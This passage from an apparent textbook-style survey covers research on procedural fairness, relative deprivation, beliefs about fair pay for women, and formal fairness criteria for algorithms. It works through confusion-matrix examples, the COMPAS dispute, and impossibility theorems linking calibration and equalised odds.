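Winning may still matter a lot, because it could make people think the judge was fairer and so make them more satisfied. The fairness ratings would then already include part of the effect of winning. Tyler interviewed people after the event and accepts that his data can't establish causation. The mock trials are better evidence because the experimenters decided who won.

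Results seem to matter most to people with strong moral convictions about them. In 2000, US federal agents took six-year-old Elián González from relatives in Miami, and he later returned to Cuba with his father. Linda Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen surveyed Americans before and after these events. Among people with strong moral convictions about the case, earlier views of how fair the government's procedures were did little to predict whether they thought the result was fair. They judged both the result and the procedure largely by whether the boy ended up where they thought he belonged.

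### Whether a hearing can pacify people

If being allowed to speak makes people think a decision is fairer, even when it doesn't change the decision, those in power can use hearings to make bad treatment more acceptable. Suppose a council signs a contract for a motorway and then holds a public meeting about whether to build it. The residents may go home calmer and less inclined to sue, even though the motorway will still be built near their homes. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, calls procedural fairness a "double-edged sword".

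The 1990 experiment supports this objection, since the students who spoke too late to change their target still gave higher ratings than those who had no say. These students may still have gained something of value if the experimenter really listened, because listening is a way of showing respect. But if the council's officials throw away their notes after the meeting, the residents have not been heard in any way that matters, and they may rate the meeting just as highly until they find out.

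Giving people a say can also backfire. Robert Folger and three colleagues found in 1979 that participants who gave their opinion could end up less satisfied than those who had never had a say. This happened when they received a poor outcome anyway and then learned that somebody else thought it was unfair. A council that regularly consults residents but ignores their views may therefore make them angrier, particularly if they talk to each other.

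Even so, a high rating for a procedure is weak evidence that it was fair. Suppose the teacher with the broken window had let every pupil speak and explained her decision before keeping them in. The pupils would probably have thought better of her, but she would still have been punishing them for damage the weather caused.

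## How social comparison and social position shape what counts as fair

Psychologists' experiments mostly show which standard of fairness people apply, while sociologists also ask where people got it. Much of the sociologists' answer is that people's expectations come from the groups and institutions around them, and that someone who has learned to expect little may think it fair to get little.

### Relative deprivation

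During the Second World War, the sociologist Samuel Stouffer directed surveys of morale in the US Army, which he and his colleagues published in 1949 as *The American Soldier*. According to *The Logic of Relative Frustration* (Berger and Diekmann, 2011), 47% of men in the air force had been promoted two years after joining, compared with 24% in the military police. But the military policemen were more satisfied with promotion than the airmen.

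According to Pettigrew's *Samuel Stouffer and Relative Deprivation* (2015), Stouffer's solution was that soldiers compared themselves with men in their own branch, because they rarely met anyone else. A military policeman who was still a private served with many other privates, while an airman who was still a private could see that nearly half of his comrades had been promoted. Stouffer used the same idea to explain why black soldiers were more satisfied in southern camps than in northern ones, despite the South's strict segregation. The soldiers in the South compared their lives with those of black civilians nearby, not black soldiers in the North.

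A person's reference group is the people she compares her own outcome with. Relative deprivation is the resentment she feels when she thinks that she, or a group she belongs to, is unfairly worse off than her reference group. Pettigrew stresses that noticing the difference isn't enough. For example, a junior doctor who knows that consultants earn far more but doesn't resent it isn't relatively deprived.

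Stouffer thought of this explanation after seeing the results, so those results can't confirm it. Pettigrew's review of later studies supports the general idea, since relative deprivation predicted a wide range of attitudes and behaviour when researchers measured individuals' resentment. But the French sociologist Raymond Boudon explained Stouffer's results differently, arguing that better prospects tempt too many people to compete.

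*The Logic of Relative Frustration* (Berger and Diekmann, 2015) illustrates Boudon's model with six people who can compete for promotion. A winner gets 9, a loser gets 5 and anyone who stays out gets 6.5. If there is one post, each person should rationally compete with a probability of about 43%, and on average about 26% of the group will compete and lose. If there are two posts, the probability rises to about 89%. Only a third of the group can win, so about 56% lose, and doubling the number of posts has more than doubled the share of disappointed people.

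Real players are more cautious. When Berger and Diekmann ran a similar game with 72 students in Zurich, 21% competed and lost when there was one post and 23% when there were two, and average satisfaction didn't fall. In the three experiments they published in 2015, the share of losers stayed level or rose slightly, but a broader measure that included everyone's comparisons showed more frustration. These results give little reason to prefer Boudon's explanation to Stouffer's, but they don't refute it, because students in a short game haven't spent two years watching their comrades win promotion.

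### Whom people compare themselves with

The British sociologist W. G. Runciman used relative deprivation to explain why people put up with large inequalities. His 1966 book *Relative Deprivation and Social Justice* drew on a 1962 survey. *Social Comparisons and Social Order* (Rose, 2006) reports that Runciman found people judged their incomes against those of others in similar situations. Few people, especially among those with low incomes, thought others were doing better than they were. A factory worker who compared his wages only with those of the next man on the line wouldn't learn how much the directors earned.

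Runciman also distinguished resentment on one's own behalf, which he called egoistic, from resentment on behalf of one's group, which he called fraternal. A nurse may resent earning less than other nurses, or she may resent that nurses earn less than police officers. The first grievance might lead her to ask for a rise or look for another job, while the second gives her more reason to join a strike.

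Research in the 1970s confirmed that people made narrow comparisons. Pahl, Rose and Spencer (2007) revisited the question in *Inequality and Quiescence*, when the heads of Britain's largest companies earned about 98 times as much as a typical employee. In six interviews and four focus groups, people aged 35 to 50 still mostly compared themselves with others like them, knew little about the extent of inequality and didn't resent the super-rich. The study was a pilot, and its sample was too small to represent Britain.

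People who don't protest against an inequality may still think it is unfair. Rose recalls that in the 1980s he and his colleagues found that many British people thought the distribution of income was unjust but believed nothing could change it. They called this attitude "informed fatalism". It differs from not noticing an inequality, which narrow comparisons can explain.

### How people come to expect what they get

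The American sociologist George Homans tried to explain how expectations turn into standards. In *Social Behavior* (1961) he argued, much as Adams did, that people expect rewards in proportion to what they put in and are angry when they get less. He had studied the office staff of a utility company, where the ledger clerks earned the same as the women who recorded customers' payments. The ledger clerks thought their job was more responsible and that they should earn a few dollars more to show it. They based this view on ordinary experience, since more responsible jobs usually did pay more. Homans later wrote that what people say ought to happen depends, in the long run, on what they find does happen.

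In 1972 Joseph Berger and three colleagues developed this idea into status value theory. They saw a gap in theories that compare only two people. If Priya earns £20 an hour and Tom earns £25 for the same work, their pay is unequal, but the comparison doesn't show whether Priya earns too little or Tom too much. To decide, people need to know what such workers usually earn. If the usual rate is £25, Priya is underpaid, and if it is £20, Tom is overpaid.

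Auspurg, Hinz and Sauer (2017), in *Why Should Women Get Less?*, explain that these beliefs about the usual reward can concern people's abilities, their achievements or simply who they are. Beliefs of the last kind can make inequality seem fair. Where men usually earn more than women, people come to see being male as a reason for higher pay. They also take higher pay as a sign of greater competence, which makes the pay gap seem justified.

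### Jasso's formula

In the late 1970s the sociologist Guillermina Jasso proposed a formula for how unjust a reward seems to somebody:

*J* = θ × ln(actual reward ÷ just reward)

The just reward is whatever the observer thinks is just, and ln is the natural logarithm. *J* is zero when the actual reward matches the just one. For good things, such as pay, θ is positive, so *J* is negative when the reward is too small and positive when it is too large. For bad things, such as prison sentences, θ is negative and the signs are reversed, so a sentence that is too long makes *J* negative. The size of θ reflects how strongly the observer expresses her judgements.

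Suppose θ is 1 and the observer thinks £40,000 is a just wage. A wage of £30,000 scores ln(0.75), or about −0.29, and a wage of £50,000 scores ln(1.25), or about +0.22. Both wages differ from the just wage by £10,000, but the shortfall produces a score further from zero. This gap grows with the size of the error. When the error is £30,000, a wage of £10,000 scores about −1.39 and a wage of £70,000 scores about +0.56.

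Fehr and Schmidt also assumed that people mind having too little at least as much as having too much, but they measured the distance from another player's money, while Jasso measures it from a standard. In Feinberg's terms, Jasso's formula is noncomparative, although the observer may well have formed an idea of a just wage by comparing people.

As the actual reward approaches zero, *J* falls without limit, so the formula implies that an employer who withheld all of a £5 bonus would seem infinitely more unjust than one who withheld half of a year's wages. It can therefore reasonably describe only moderate departures from the fair reward. Within that range, if researchers know what someone earns and how unfair an observer thinks it is, they can also use the formula to calculate the wage that the observer would think fair.

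### An experiment on fair pay for women

In a 2009 survey of the German population, Auspurg and colleagues showed 1,604 adults short descriptions of imaginary full-time employees and asked them to rate each employee's pay from −5 (unfairly low) to +5 (unfairly high). Each person saw 10, 20 or 30 descriptions, and the survey collected 26,207 ratings. One described a 50-year-old woman with two children and no vocational training, an experienced clerk who earned €1,200 a month before tax. The sociologists varied the employees' sex, age, occupation, pay and other details so that sex was unrelated to the rest. On average, the women had the same jobs, qualifications and pay as the men.

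Respondents tended to rate the men as underpaid and the women as overpaid. Being a woman moved an employee's rating 0.233 points toward overpaid, and each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of pay moved it 2.873 points the same way. A woman would therefore have to earn about 92% of a man's pay (e^(−0.233/2.873)) to get the same rating, so a fair wage of €3,000 a month for a man corresponded to about €2,760 for an equally qualified woman. Female respondents showed this bias as much as male ones. When the survey later asked directly, 94.5% of respondents said that an employee's sex shouldn't matter at all.

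Overall, women's ratings of overpayment were no higher than men's, even among women in occupations that were at least 70% female. This counts against the idea that women accept lower pay because they compare themselves mainly with other women, who also earn less. If that were the reason, women should have lower standards for everybody and rate the imaginary men as overpaid too. Women and men also allowed the same extra pay for children, so women did not give more weight to need.

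Respondents might also have treated sex as a clue to something the description left out, such as experience. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and it should fade as people learn more about the employee. The sociologists therefore randomly assigned respondents to descriptions with 5, 8 or 12 details. The wage respondents considered fair for a woman was 92% of a man's with five details, 94% with eight and 91% with twelve, which included job performance. Respondents did use the extra information, since the weight they gave to age fell by about half when the description included experience.

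Status value theory explains these results better. It predicts that men and women will both believe that men merit more, and that extra facts won't remove this belief. It also predicts that people learn the belief from the inequality around them, and respondents did accept a larger gap when the gap in their own occupation was larger. In the University of Konstanz's *Fair inequality?*, Thomas Hinz, one of the three sociologists, says that people had become used to unequal wages. But people who already accepted unequal pay may have been more willing to stay in occupations where it was common. The theory also predicted a larger gap for jobs that mostly men do, but the data didn't show one. The gap was about as large for clerks as for managers.

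More surprisingly, good work raised the pay respondents considered fair for a man more than for a woman, and poor work also lowered it more. The usual theory of double standards predicts that people will overlook women's successes and punish their failures, but these respondents seem to have given less weight to women's performance, whether good or poor.

The German result may not hold everywhere. Similar surveys in Switzerland, Ukraine and the United States found that people thought lower pay for women was fair, but studies of students found no gap or a small one in women's favour. Students may be more egalitarian because they are young, or because they haven't yet worked in places where men earn more. *Gender Bias in Justice Evaluations of Earnings* (Sauer, 2020) also calls the earlier findings mixed. Feess, Feld and Noy found that Americans judge discrimination against women more harshly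 than the same discrimination against men. This is compatible with the German result, because people can condemn discrimination when they recognise it and still discriminate when rating one clerk's salary at a time.

What to do about the gap depends on the explanation. If women accepted low pay because they didn't know what men earned, publishing everyone's salaries would help. Auspurg and colleagues warn that if status value theory is right, publishing salaries could make things worse by reminding people that men usually earn more. They think working regularly with women in senior, well-paid jobs would help more.

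### Rival standards of worth

People also argue about the standards they have learned. In *On Justification* (1991), the French sociologist Luc Boltanski and the economist Laurent Thévenot argued that people who have to defend an arrangement to others appeal to a standard of worth, a view about what makes one person count for more than another in the matter at hand. They described six standards and traced each to a classic text, such as one by Rousseau for the civic standard and one by Adam Smith for the market standard. A restaurant owner could use any of the six to choose a head chef.

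| Standard | What gives a person worth | Who should be head chef |
|---|---|---|
| Inspired | Originality and passion | The cook who invents the best dishes |
| Domestic | Loyalty and a trusted place in a tradition | The cook whom the old chef trained |
| Fame | Being known and admired | The cook whom diners have heard of |
| Civic | Representing the common interest | The cook whom the staff elect |
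| Market | Success in selling what others want | The cook whose dishes earn the most |
| Industrial | Efficiency and expertise | The cook who gets every order out on time |

Each standard has its own tests, and people can object either that a test was carried out badly or that it applies the wrong standard. A cook who complains that the owner counted the takings on her day off accepts the market test, so better figures could settle the matter. If she says instead that takings are the wrong way to choose a chef, better figures won't help, because she and the owner are using different standards. They may have to compromise, perhaps by letting the staff choose between the two cooks whose dishes sell best.

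Deutsch thought people choose a rule to suit their group's goal. Boltanski and Thévenot's account is more useful when members disagree about the goal, as people in a workplace often do. It also suggests why the German respondents denied a preference that their ratings revealed. All six standards assume that people share a common humanity and that anyone could in principle become worthy, so "because she is a woman" isn't an acceptable defence of low pay. The domestic standard came closest to allowing such a defence in the past, when employers justified men's higher wages as the income of a family's breadwinner.

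The account is weaker on power. The owner chooses the test, even if the cook has an excellent argument. Boltanski's later book *On Critique* (2009) gives institutions and domination a larger role.

### Whether sociology can say that something is unfair

If people learn their standards of fairness from society and then argue over them, fairness can seem like a social construct. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe, 2021) describes a line of thought in law and the social sciences which holds that people continually construct fairness and that it is never given in advance. This leaves open whether sociologists can say that something is unfair or only that people think so.

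The German sociologist Max Weber held that people can learn from social science what their values imply and what they would have to give up to act on them, but not which values to have. Much research on justice follows him. Jasso's slides list four central questions for the field: what people think is just, how their ideas affect what happens, how large an injustice is, and what its consequences are. None of these is about what is actually just, and even the size of an injustice depends on the observer's own idea of a just reward.

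Suppose a woman earns €2,760 a month where equally qualified men earn €3,000, and she thinks this is fair. By her own standard *J* is zero, which indicates no injustice. If we take €3,000 as the just wage, *J* is ln(0.92), or about −0.08. The formula works equally well with either number, and surveying her opinions can't establish that she ought to have used €3,000.

Sociologists can criticise some judgements without choosing a standard of their own. Nearly all the German respondents rejected sex as a reason for paying people differently, but as a group they went on to use it, which broke their own rule. The same criticism wouldn't apply to someone who openly believes that men should earn more.

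In the last part of his book, Runciman used an early version of Rawls's original position to judge which grievances were justified. He concluded that people's resentment often didn't match what justice would support. This approach lets a sociologist say that some people have more to complain about than they realise, but the standard for that judgment comes from philosophy rather than from the survey.

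Sociologists still need a standard for judging a belief after they have shown where it came from. Respondents may have learned from unequal workplaces that women should earn less, but people also learned from laws, unions and schools that women should earn the same. If learning a belief from society discredited it, both beliefs would be discredited. To show that the first is mistaken, we need a reason why equal work merits equal pay, and most of the respondents could probably have given one.

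## Formal fairness criteria for algorithms

To test a computer program for unfairness, we need a standard precise enough to calculate. Computer scientists have proposed many, mostly for programs that make predictions about people, such as who will repay a loan or which defendants will reoffend. Psychologists worked out several of these criteria decades ago, before such programs existed, to judge school and employment tests.

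### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier is a rule that uses data about people to put them into categories. Many classifiers give each person a score, such as an estimated probability of reoffending, and compare it with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags a defendant who scores 0.6 but not one who scores 0.4. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would flag both. A lower threshold flags more people who will reoffend, but also more who won't.

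Suppose a court uses such a tool on two groups of 100 defendants each. In group 1, 50 people reoffend, and in group 2, 20 do, so the base rates are 50% and 20%. The tool flags 50 people in group 1, of whom 40 reoffend, and 20 in group 2, of whom 16 reoffend. A confusion matrix counts the right and wrong predictions.

| | Flagged, reoffended (true positives) | Flagged, didn't reoffend (false positives) | Not flagged, reoffended (false negatives) | Not flagged, didn't reoffend (true negatives) |
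|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Group 2 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 76 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with the trait whom the tool flags. Here it is 40 out of 50 in group 1 and 16 out of 20 in group 2, or 80% in both. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the trait whom the tool flags, which is 10 out of 50 (20%) in group 1 and 4 out of 80 (5%) in group 2. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the trait, which is 80% in both groups.

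These rates are easy to mix up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry describes the false positive rate as the share of flagged people who lack the trait, which is a different quantity. In our example, that share is 20% in both groups, so it wouldn't show that, among people who won't reoffend, those in group 1 are four times as likely to be flagged.

In the formulas below, *G* is a person's group, *Y* = 1 means she has the trait, *Ŷ* = 1 means the tool flags her, and *S* is her score. P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = 1) is the probability that the tool flags someone, given that she is in group 1.

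### Leaving out the protected attribute

A protected attribute is a trait, such as race or sex, on which a decision must not discriminate. The simplest safeguard is to leave it out of the data, so that the prediction *Ŷ* depends only on other facts *X* about the person, *Ŷ* = *f*(*X*). *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) calls this "fairness through unawareness" and notes that it began as a baseline for comparison with other methods.

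Its weakness is that other facts can reveal the attribute. In a segregated city, for example, a postcode may indicate someone's race almost as well as asking them would. We can't use the confusion matrix to check whether our tool meets this criterion, because the criterion concerns the tool's inputs, while the next four concern its outputs.

### Comparing rates between groups

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the tool to flag the same share of each group:

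P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = 1) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = 2)

Our tool fails, since it flags 50% of one group and 20% of the other. American employment law has a looser version, the "four-fifths rule". According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact under this rule. If we count not being flagged as being selected, the groups' selection rates are 50% and 80%. The first is 62.5% of the second, so the tool fails this version too.

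A tool that made no mistakes would also fail demographic parity here, because it would flag exactly 50 people in group 1 and 20 in group 2. This was one reason why Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalised odds instead. Their criterion requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = 1) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = 2), for *y* = 1 and *y* = 0

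Our tool meets the condition for *y* = 1 but not for *y* = 0. Hardt and his co-authors call the condition for *y* = 1 alone "equal opportunity". They meant it for cases where *Y* = 1 is something good, such as repaying a loan, so that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan in either group.

They also showed how to adjust a finished tool by setting different thresholds for different groups or adding random choices. In our example, the court could cancel a random 4% of the flags in group 2 and flag a random 16% of the people in that group whom the tool had cleared. On average, it would then flag 16 of the 20 reoffenders and 16 of the other 80 people, which gives group 2 the same rates as group 1 (80% and 20%). This is levelling down, because it harms people in group 2 who wouldn't have reoffended and helps no one in group 1. Also, only half of the flagged people in group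 2 would reoffend.

That result would violate predictive parity, which requires the positive predictive value to be the same in each group:

P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *G* = 1) = P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *G* = 2)

The original tool satisfies it, with 80% in both groups. Equalised odds and predictive parity use the same counts, but equalised odds measures how often the tool flagged people who reoffended and, separately, people who didn't, while predictive parity measures how often the people it flagged went on to reoffend.

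Calibration within groups applies to the scores rather than the flags. Of the people in each group who score 0.7, 70% should have the trait, and likewise for every other score:

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = *g*) = *s*, for every score *s* and group *g*

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a weaker version of calibration, which requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate in both groups, whatever that rate is. Calibration was already a widely accepted standard in educational and psychological testing.

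Suppose our tool gives a score of 0.8 to everyone it flags and 0.2 to everyone else. In both groups 80% of the flagged people reoffend, so the tool satisfies predictive parity. In group 1, 10 of the 50 unflagged people reoffend, which matches their score of 0.2. In group 2 only 4 of the 80 unflagged people do, so their score should be 0.05 and the tool isn't calibrated.

Scores can also be calibrated in both groups even though the share of flagged people who have the trait differs between them. For example, one group might have 10 flagged people with a score of 0.6 and 30 with a score of 0.9, while another has 30 with a score of 0.6 and 10 with a score of 0.9. If the scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, 82.5% of the flagged people in the first group will have the trait, but only 67.5% in the second.

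### Comparing individuals

A tool can satisfy a group criterion and still treat particular people arbitrarily. For instance, it could meet demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, therefore proposed individual fairness, a mathematical form of the old rule to treat like cases alike. For any two people *x* and *y*, it requires that

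*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

Here *d* measures how different the two people are for the purpose at hand, *M*(*x*) gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes for *x*, and *D* measures how different two sets of probabilities are. If the only outcomes are a flag and no flag, *D* can be the difference between the two people's chances of a flag. So if two defendants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of a flag, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

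A fixed threshold easily breaks this rule. A threshold of 0.5, for example, flags someone who scores 0.51 but not a nearly identical person who scores 0.49. A tool that follows the rule will often have to leave some decisions to chance, as Broome's weighted lotteries do. Giving everyone the same chance also satisfies the rule, so designers look for the most useful tool among those that satisfy it.

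Choosing *d* is the difficult part. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might set it, and that it should be public and open to revision. They also prove that individual fairness leads to demographic parity only when the two groups as a whole are close together as measured by *d*.

Counterfactual fairness compares a person with herself. It requires that a prediction would have been the same if she had belonged to a different group, with everything that follows from that change:

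P(*Ŷ*(*G* ← *g*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *G* = *g*) = P(*Ŷ*(*G* ← *g*′) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *G* = *g*)

*Ŷ*(*G* ← *g*′) is the prediction she would have received if her group had been *g*′. To work this out, we need a causal model of which facts about people affect which other facts. We use what we know about her to estimate background factors we can't observe, change her group in the model, and recalculate everything that depends on it.

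In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one race also like red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. A car insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge careful drivers of that race without asking about race.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a person's liking for red equals her aggression, plus 2 if she belongs to that race. If two drivers both score 5 for liking red and only the first belongs to that race, their aggression levels are 3 and 5. The insurer needs to know their race to tell them apart, so the prediction that uses race is the fair one here. If the first driver had belonged to another race, she would have liked red less, but her aggression and therefore her premium would have stayed the same.

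### Test fairness in the 1960s and 1970s

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned racial discrimination by larger employers and by government agencies that receive federal money, including universities. People soon asked whether the tests these institutions used were discriminatory. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) shows that the researchers who studied this question arrived at many of the fairness criteria that computer scientists use today.

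| Researchers | What the criterion requires | Closest modern criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Guion (1966) | Equal chances of being hired for people with equal chances of succeeding in the job | Individual fairness |
| Darlington (1971) | No correlation between group and test score | Demographic parity |
| Cole (1973) | Equal true positive rates | Equal opportunity |
| Linn (1973) | Equal positive predictive values | Predictive parity |
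| Petersen and Novick (1976) | Equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates | Equalised odds |

Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service proposed an early definition of bias. Suppose a college uses one formula to predict grades from test scores. Under her definition, the test is biased for a group if these predictions are consistently too high or too low for its members. We can check this for one group without looking at any other. Cleary compared students' scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, with their later grades at three colleges and found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for black students than they earned.

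In 1971 Robert Thorndike objected that fairness depends on how a college uses the scores, not just on the test. He wanted the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed to be the same in each group. Our tool meets this criterion, since it flags 50 people in a group with 50 reoffenders and 20 in a group with 20. Hutchinson and Mitchell found no modern counterpart to Thorndike's criterion.

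That same year, Richard Darlington put these ideas into a common form using correlations. Suppose the correlation between group and later success is 0.2, and the correlation between test score and success is 0.5. Cleary's criterion requires a correlation between group and score of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, while Thorndike's requires 0.2. A third criterion, which resembles equalised odds, requires 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The three agree only if the test predicts success perfectly or if group and success are unrelated, two exceptions that computer scientists rediscovered 45 years later.

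At least one of these criteria, demographic parity, has affected real decisions. In 1981 the US Employment Service began ranking each test-taker only against members of the same ethnic group. This "race-norming" gave every group the same distribution of scores, so any cut-off would select the same share of each group, as demographic parity requires. Congress banned the practice in 1991.

By then, research on mathematical definitions of test fairness had largely stopped. Several researchers had concluded that the criteria reflected different values, and that no one could choose between those values using statistics. Nancy Cole, whose own criterion is in the table, wrote in 2001 that three decades of research had produced no analysis that could unequivocally show whether a test was fair.

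### The COMPAS dispute

The question came up again in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe, of bias against black defendants. The tool scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, and American courts use it in decisions about bail and sentencing. COMPAS does not use race to calculate the score.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores of 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. The journalists counted a new arrest as reoffending and a medium or high score (5 or more) as a flag. Their counts give these rates:

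| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (reoffenders not flagged) | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants with no new arrest, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a medium or high COMPAS score. Among those who were arrested again, white people were much more likely to have a low score. COMPAS therefore fails equalised odds by a wide margin.

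Northpointe answered that the tool satisfies predictive parity, which the last row of the table roughly supports. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, made a similar defence by comparing rearrest rates at each risk level. Police rearrested 29% of low-risk white defendants and 35% of low-risk black defendants. The figures were 53% and 56% at medium risk, and 73% and 75% at high risk. Rearrest rates at each level were therefore nearly the same for both races, though the scores slightly understated the risk for black defendants, especially at the low level. ProPublica stood by its findings.

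Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe had designed these scores for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial, and that the journalists should not have merged medium with high risk. The first objection applies partly to Broward County, which was using the scores before trial. As for the second, the disparity remained when ProPublica counted only high scores as flags, with black defendants three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely flagged.

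*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the journalists had built their data set in a way that inflated the two-year rate of reoffending to 45.1%, when it should have been 36.2%. The base rates and predictive values in the table are therefore probably too high. The error hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, on which the accusation is based.

### Why the criteria conflict

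Both sides could be right about their numbers because predictive parity and equalised odds usually can't both hold when base rates differ. Chouldechova showed this with an equation derived from the confusion matrix.

Let *p* be a group's base rate and *n* its size. The group then has *pn* people with the trait, and the tool correctly flags TPR × *pn* of them. For each correct flag, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. With a PPV of 80%, for example, that is 0.2/0.8, or one false flag for every four correct ones. The number of false positives is therefore TPR × *pn* × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*n* people without the trait gives the false positive rate:

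FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% in group 1 and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% in group 2. The last two factors are the same in both groups, so the difference comes entirely from the base rates. If PPV and TPR are equal across groups but *p* isn't, the false positive rates must differ, unless the tool makes no false positives or never flags anyone correctly.

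We could make the false positive rates equal if the tool caught fewer reoffenders in group 1. To lower group 1's false positive rate to 5% while keeping its PPV at 80%, the tool would have to catch only 20% of the group's reoffenders instead of 80%.

The equation also shows how much of the COMPAS disparity came from base rates. The factor *p*/(1 − *p*) was about 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, so with equal PPVs and equal TPRs, the false positive rate would still have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS correctly flagged a larger share of black reoffenders (72%, compared with 52% of white reoffenders). The headline of ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* was right that a tool with predictive parity would have had unequal errors, but the gap didn't have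 to be as large as it was.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

1. The scores are calibrated within groups.
2. People who have the trait get the same average score in each group.
3. People who don't have the trait get the same average score in each group.

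They prove that all three conditions can hold at once only if the data allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates. If the conditions hold approximately, one of these exceptions must also hold approximately. The theorem doesn't depend on how anyone produces the scores, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risks by intuition.

We can check this by calibrating our tool's scores, which become 0.8 and 0.2 in group 1 and 0.8 and 0.05 in group 2. Reoffenders then have similar average scores, 0.68 in group 1 and 0.65 in group 2. But people who don't reoffend average 0.32 in group 1 and about 0.09 in group 2.

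Better predictions reduce the conflict. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) proves that if scores are calibrated for the population as a whole, a weighted sum of the violations of the three conditions equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how differently the groups are represented among people with and without the trait. In our example, group 1 makes up 71% of reoffenders and 38% of everyone else, a difference of 0.33. The mean squared error of the corrected scores is 0.115, so the total is about 0.038. Halving the error would halve the total, while an adjustment that leaves the error unchanged can only move unfairness from one condition to another. But violations in opposite directions cancel out in the sum, so a small total doesn't guarantee that each violation is small.

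Demographic parity also conflicts with equalised odds. A group's share of flags is *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR, where *p* is its base rate. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, and a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in both groups, the tool would flag 50% of group 1 and 32% of group 2. If base rates differ, the shares can match only when TPR equals FPR, so the tool flags reoffenders no more often than anyone else and is useless. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, 2026) therefore recommends checking the base rates before relying on demographic parity. Calibrated scores can't have the same distribution in both groups either, because their average in each group equals that group's base rate.

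*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) goes further and proves that no finite list of such criteria can certify that a tool is fair. If the data for two groups differ at all, some comparison between them will reveal a difference, even when the tool passes every test on the list and the base rates are equal. But not every difference is unfair. If two groups of defendants differed only in shoe size, a criterion that detected this would give nobody a reason to complain.

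Kusner and colleagues try to avoid the conflict by changing what the tool predicts. They think that if group membership is a cause of the trait, decisions should be based on a prediction of only the part it didn't cause. For example, prejudiced employers may leave some people without work and so unable to repay their loans. By construction, the remaining part of the trait is unrelated to group, so the base rates no longer differ and the criteria no longer conflict. To do this for our defendants, the court would need to know why 50% of one group reoffend and only 20% of the other, which the confusion matrix doesn't show.

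## Whether the formal criteria capture fairness

The principle "treat like cases alike" supports both sides of the COMPAS dispute. Northpointe counted defendants as alike if they had the same score, while ProPublica counted them as alike if they both reoffended or both did not. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, explains that we can start from the score and ask how well it predicts what defendants do, or start from what they did and ask how well the score captured it.

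*Fairness as Equal Concession* (van Nood and Yeomans, 2021) describes equal error rates, calibration and demographic parity as ways of applying the rule that like cases should be treated alike. Westen's objection applies here, because the rule doesn't tell us which likenesses matter. A tool that meets one of these criteria treats people alike in one respect, but we still need an argument that fairness depends on that respect.

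### Hedden's coins

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tries to settle the matter with a case in which the predictions are obviously fair. Everyone gets a biased coin at random, with a label that gives its chance of landing heads. Everyone then goes at random to room A or room B, and we have to predict whose coin will land heads. Our method is to use the number on the label as the person's score and predict heads if it is above 0.5. Nobody could predict better than this, and the method takes no notice of rooms. The argument then runs as follows:

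1. This method is perfectly fair to the people in both rooms.
2. With some arrangements of coins, it violates every criterion on a list of eleven except calibration within groups.
3. If a criterion is necessary for fairness, a perfectly fair method can't violate it.
4. So none of the criteria on the list is necessary for fairness, except perhaps calibration within groups.

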